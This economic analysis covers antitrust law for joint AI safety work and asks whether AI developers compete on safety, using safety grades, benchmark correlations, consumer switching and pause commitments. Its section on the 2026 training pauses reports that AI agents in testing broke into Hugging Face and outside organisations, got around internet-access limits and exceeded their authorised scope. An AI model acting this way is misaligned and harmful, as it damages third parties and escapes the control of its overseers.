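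The 2000 guidelines also protected joint research if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside it. If we count developers within half a year of the best model as comparable, a joint project between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early August 2026 would have left only two others, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The more useful precedent may be the two agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which explained that companies could usually share technical information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a good model for sharing information about flaws in AI models and defenses against attacks. The statement is poorly suited to agreements on release dates or the pace of development, because those concern output and strategy.

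The Justice Department was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer that wanted one, but said in mid-September that none had asked. Developers can also describe a specific plan and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to sue.

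Officials of both parties doubt that developers need more than this. The Mondaq article quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI said its talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. They may disagree less than it seems, because OpenAI was apparently describing talks about safety practices, and Amodei also wanted to discuss the pace of development.

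Congress has already created a limited exemption through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The act was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and the House of Representatives has voted to extend it to 2035 in the annual defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI developers. It would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, whose list does not include agreements to slow development.

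Guidance from the agencies would not stop private lawsuits, though it might persuade a judge. The subscribers' suit, filed on 18 September, could be the first test. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but say that the developers unlawfully agreed to slow down. Much of their evidence is that other chief executives publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day he made it, though they could have endorsed it without agreeing to carry it out.

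The AI subscribers will also have to show that they lost something. In a separate case, a federal judge dismissed claims that Google's default-search contracts had held back innovation, because the consumers who sued had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. When Michigan accused oil companies of delaying renewable energy, a court there found too little legal support for the state's theories about lost variety and innovation, as Skadden reports. The subscribers may find their loss easier to prove if a developer is holding back a finished model, since they could then point to a specific product they would have had sooner.

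## Whether AI developers compete on safety

Developers compete on safety if buyers can observe it, value it and switch products because of it, and if firms adjust it in response to rivals. This may differ between the safety of users and the safety of third parties.

### What buyers can observe

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, its known dangers and how they tested it. Buyers can't check these claims. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading developers are disclosing less, and independent tests don't always confirm what they report.

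An outside rating could help. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

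| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | C- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F | D |
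| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

The other two areas are risk assessment, where OpenAI did best, and governance. "Existential safety" means plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Small differences in these scores mean very little. Alibaba's letter grade is at least as good as Z.ai's in all six areas, yet Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher, presumably because of rounding. The institute gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C on its scorecard, probably because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

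The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. It also can't verify what companies report, and it has too little information to judge how well they protect their models from theft. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

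Some of the indicators are open to dispute. One of the ten for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, a call that a reasonable buyer might oppose. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework does not suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection is partly fair, since a developer that publishes a model cannot stop others from training away its safeguards. But Mistral could have published a safety framework and still released open models.

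The reviewers also disagreed with one another about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found almost nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a buyer can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

How well developers protect outsiders is especially hard to observe. Reviewers found almost no truly independent review of developers' safety tests, and some developers pay their external testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely before external testing finished. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than others even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

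### Benchmarks that mostly measure ability

A buyer might instead compare models on safety benchmarks, but many of these largely measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into one score per model. They chose the combination on which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher ability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks, using a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

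| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer that simply trained a bigger model could therefore expect better results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and could advertise them as progress on safety. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

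A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is still safer for its user, whatever the reason. But a safety score that rises automatically with ability isn't evidence that firms adjust safety separately to win buyers. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with ability. Their figures come from very old models, so the correlations may have changed.

The Center for AI Safety, where several of these researchers worked, now curates benchmarks that cover honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse. The Future of Life Institute uses them alongside three other sets of tests, but treats good results as a minimum. Its reviewers compared passing such tests to "basic functionality". This year the institute added indicators for serious incidents and for military use, neither of which a company can improve just by training a more capable model.

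### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

The clearest case of buyers acting on a developer's principles began with a dispute over military use. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic wanted guarantees against the military using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government refused, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026).

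Consumers reacted immediately. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026). Claude became the most downloaded app in the US the same day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 288 million in February and 722 million in March, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

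Claude was already growing fast, and Anthropic had released a new model on 5 February. If visits had risen by the same percentage in March as in February, there would have been about 409 million in March. The other 313 million are a rough estimate of the visits the dispute added, whether people came because of the publicity or on principle. The figure counts visits rather than people, so one curious person may be counted many times.

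The number of people who left is uncertain. The campaign group QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, but KTVU explains that this total includes people who only pledged to leave or shared the news on social media. Mint's *AI market rivalry is intensifying to threaten software services* (2026) attributes QuitGPT's beginnings to executives' political ties and campaign funding, not to safety.

OpenAI probably lost little revenue. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) describes a scenario in which 10 million people leave, or about 1% of weekly users. If 5% of them paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of its 2026 revenue target of $30 billion. People who care enough to leave may be more likely to subscribe, but even if half of them had paid, the loss would have been 4%.

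The episode fits poorly with the theory that buyers ignore harm to outsiders, because most ChatGPT users had little reason to fear that autonomous weapons would harm them, although Americans might have feared surveillance. *Pathways to AGI* treats the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its commercial interest may coincide more than its critics thought.

But users seem to have responded more to a public quarrel than to the two companies' safety practices. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Digiday describes the public as responding to "the fight it can see", not the fine print. OpenAI's chief executive said its contract contained technical safeguards, but customers could not compare these with the guarantees Anthropic had wanted.

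The Pentagon was also a buyer, and it wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic's refusal attracted consumers but lost it the Pentagon, a large customer. OpenAI won the contract, though some of its users left. Because consumers and the Pentagon wanted opposite things, competition in the same week gave developers reasons both to keep restrictions and to loosen them.

### Whether the switching lasted

ChatGPT's share kept falling after March, but it had been falling since long before then. Mint puts its share of the chatbot market at over 86% in 2024 and about 64.5% by early 2026, before the Pentagon deal. Google's Gemini rose from 5.7% to 21.5% in a year. Blacker (2026), of the app-data firm Apptopia, reported that by March no app had more than half of US use and that Claude was getting better at retaining users. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*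 that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini. These sources may define the market differently, so the figures don't form a single series.

Gemini's growth is poor evidence that buyers were choosing products based on military ethics. Google had also reversed an earlier ban on military uses and was seeking defence work, according to the Future of Life Institute. Someone who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal had little reason to prefer Gemini. Google's phones and office software are a simpler explanation for most of Gemini's gains.

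Many of the people who joined Claude in March would probably leave within a year even if they never changed their minds about the Pentagon. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports, from card data for 174 million consumers, that the biggest AI providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. Many people also use several assistants, so someone who starts using Claude has not necessarily stopped using ChatGPT. Of 237 people surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% used a single platform. Fourteen had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. These numbers suggest that switching is easy, but they don't show why people switched.

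A better test would compare everyone who joined Claude in March with everyone who joined in January. If 45% of the January group and 60% of the March group were still paying a year after joining, the dispute would seem to have brought in unusually loyal customers. If both figures were 45%, it would have led ordinary customers to join sooner.

### What businesses will pay for

The consumer surge affected the smaller part of Anthropic's business, because about 80% of its revenue comes from companies and software developers, according to *The Inference Bottleneck*. These buyers care about mistakes and leaks that would cost them money, but there is less evidence that they pay to protect outsiders. Anthropic had the highest safety grade of any developer and DeepSeek had an F, yet *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly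 moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek because DeepSeek was so much cheaper.

Lindy is only one company, but the recent rise in open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter suggests the same thing. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all publish such models, and none of the four has an overall grade above D-. However, a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send its data to a developer, so it may be choosing a model that protects the company better but other people less.

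A choice experiment would be more useful here than asking buyers whether safety matters to them, because they can say yes without paying more. Researchers could offer companies the same model with and without an independently tested safeguard, and vary the extra charge. Suppose 70% choose the safeguard when it is free, 50% when it adds 5% to the price and 20% when it adds 10%. The median buyer would then pay about 5% more for it. Researchers could also tell half the companies that the safeguard protects their own data, and the other half that it protects strangers. The difference in answers would show how much less buyers would pay to protect strangers.

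### Matching rivals upwards

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety to create reputational pressure that counteracts commercial incentives to neglect it. If this worked, or if buyers rewarded safety, firms would probably copy one another's safety improvements.

AI developers sometimes compete on safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company and can check what it does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. His response is the most direct evidence that a developer has raised its standards in response to a rival, but so far it is only a promise. A developer also gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by delaying a model, unless the evaluators can stop a release.

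Other improvements may be due more to the law than to rivalry. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. They did so as compliance deadlines approached in the US and the EU. To show that rivalry was responsible, one would need to find firms doing more than the new laws require.

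The grades don't suggest a general rise. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded both last winter and this summer, Meta improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Part of the decline may come from stricter grading, because the reviewers may expect more from companies whose models have become more dangerous. The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer.

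### Clauses about rivals

Developers' policies contain more explicit evidence of downward pressure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements in response to rivals' releases. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 replaced a pledge to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer concluded that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices." Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

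Such clauses can protect safety, because a threat to match a rival's cuts can deter the rival from making them. Suppose two firms each earn 5 a year if both keep an expensive safeguard and 4 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that firm earns 7 and the other earns 2. If a firm's rival has promised to keep the safeguard no matter what, the firm gains 2 by dropping its own. If the rival would immediately follow, the firm's profit would fall from 5 to 4, so the firm does better to keep the safeguard.

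But this only works if firms notice quickly. If the first firm earns 7 for a fraction f of the year before its rival follows, dropping the safeguard pays when:

7f + 4(1 − f) > 5, or f > 1/3

The rival has to notice and respond within four months, which is difficult when the safeguard is a test inside a company or when, as the reviewers complained, frameworks rarely contain measurable thresholds. The arrangement also fails if a third developer doesn't care about the safeguard. A release by that developer could free the other two from their commitments, even if neither wanted to drop the safeguard first.

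### The pauses of August and September

In the late summer of 2026, developers restricted their own work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training again. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

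Concern about sales could explain the shelved release, since an agent that goes beyond its instructions is a problem for the companies that use it as well as for outsiders. It explains the training pauses less well. OpenAI's run rate kept rising in September, so customers don't seem to have left in large numbers after the attack on Hugging Face, though more might have left if OpenAI had not paused.

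Liability and regulation fit the pauses in training better. The attack had an identifiable victim that could sue. Developers had also just seen a government force one of them to suspend a product. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. NDTV, which describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners, says it lasted from 12 to 30 June. Those 18 days are more than a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in front.

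The companies may also have believed that continuing was dangerous. The best evidence of this belief would be a costly pause before any outsider knew of a problem. The August pause doesn't qualify, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. The September pause is a better candidate, because OpenAI said it paused after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, which an outsider might never have noticed. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. If the AP is right, fear of regulation is again a good explanation.

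Liability and regulation are therefore probably the main reasons for the training pauses, while sales explain the shelved release at least as well. Conviction may also have played a part, because an incident gives a company all four reasons at once. OpenAI was also in a position to wait. GPT-6 Astra already led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September, and OpenAI had a successor on sale by mid-November. A developer that was behind would have lost its chance to catch up by waiting.

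### Race to the top or race to the bottom

Optimists describe a race to the top, in which a developer that does better on safety wins buyers and its rivals have to follow. Pessimists think a developer that spends time on safety falls behind and then cuts its precautions, which leads to a race to the bottom. They disagree most about what happens when models become equally good. Optimists expect buyers who see little difference in performance to choose on safety. In the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, by contrast, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

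| Event | Race to the top | Race to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| The performance gap narrows | Safety decides more purchases, so firms improve it | Firms cut precautions to stay level |
| One firm adds a costly safeguard | It gains buyers and rivals copy it | It loses ground and drops the safeguard |
| A careless developer catches up | Careful buyers avoid it | Others use it to justify lower standards |
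| An incident harms outsiders | Buyers leave the firm responsible | Its sales hardly change |

The gap between the top two firms has stayed small since mid-2025, and four leading developers weakened their pause commitments during that period or shortly before. This fits the pessimistic reading, as does OpenAI's growth after the attack on Hugging Face. The surge to Claude and the promise about evaluators fit the optimistic one.

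Both may be right about different features. The three leading developers have grades between B- and B+ for information sharing, which outsiders can see and which costs fairly little. Their grades for existential safety are D or D+, and there the work is expensive and most of the benefit would go to people other than their customers. This pattern roughly fits the theory of hidden quality and outside harm. It also suggests that rules and independent tests would do most good where buyers can't see what a developer does or wouldn't benefit from it.

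### Adding safety to a measure of leadership

If some buyers care about safety, a measure of which firm leads might include it. The simplest way is to add a safety score to a performance score:

combined score = ECI score + k × safety grade

A combined score can count each safety grade point as k ECI points. In September, OpenAI led Anthropic by 166 to 164 on the ECI, while Anthropic led by 2.66 to 2.28 on the summer's safety grades. Anthropic therefore has the higher combined score if 0.38k is more than 2, which means k is above about 5.3. The frontier has recently risen by 14 ECI points a year, so a buyer would rank Anthropic above OpenAI only if they valued one grade point at more than about four and a half months of progress. Buyers will differ on that, but a published ranking has to use one value of k for everybody.

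The safety grade already hides a similar choice. Meta has a D- for current harms and a C- for its safety framework, and Z.ai has the reverse. If we count only these two areas and weight them equally, the companies tie at 1.2. That tie wouldn't help a buyer worried about how a model behaves today, who might prefer Z.ai, or an official worried about what the developer will do with its next model, who might prefer Meta.

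Keeping the scores separate avoids this. As with price and performance, we could list the developers that no rival beats on both performance and safety. In July 2026 the list contained only Anthropic, which was first on both. In September it also included OpenAI.

We could also set a minimum grade and count only the developers that meet it. In early August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Alibaba all had models within half a year of the best. A buyer who insisted on a grade of at least C would have had only Anthropic and OpenAI to choose from, since Alibaba had a D- and Moonshot had no grade. If the available firms shared such buyers' business equally, the minimum would double the HHI from 2,500 to 5,000.
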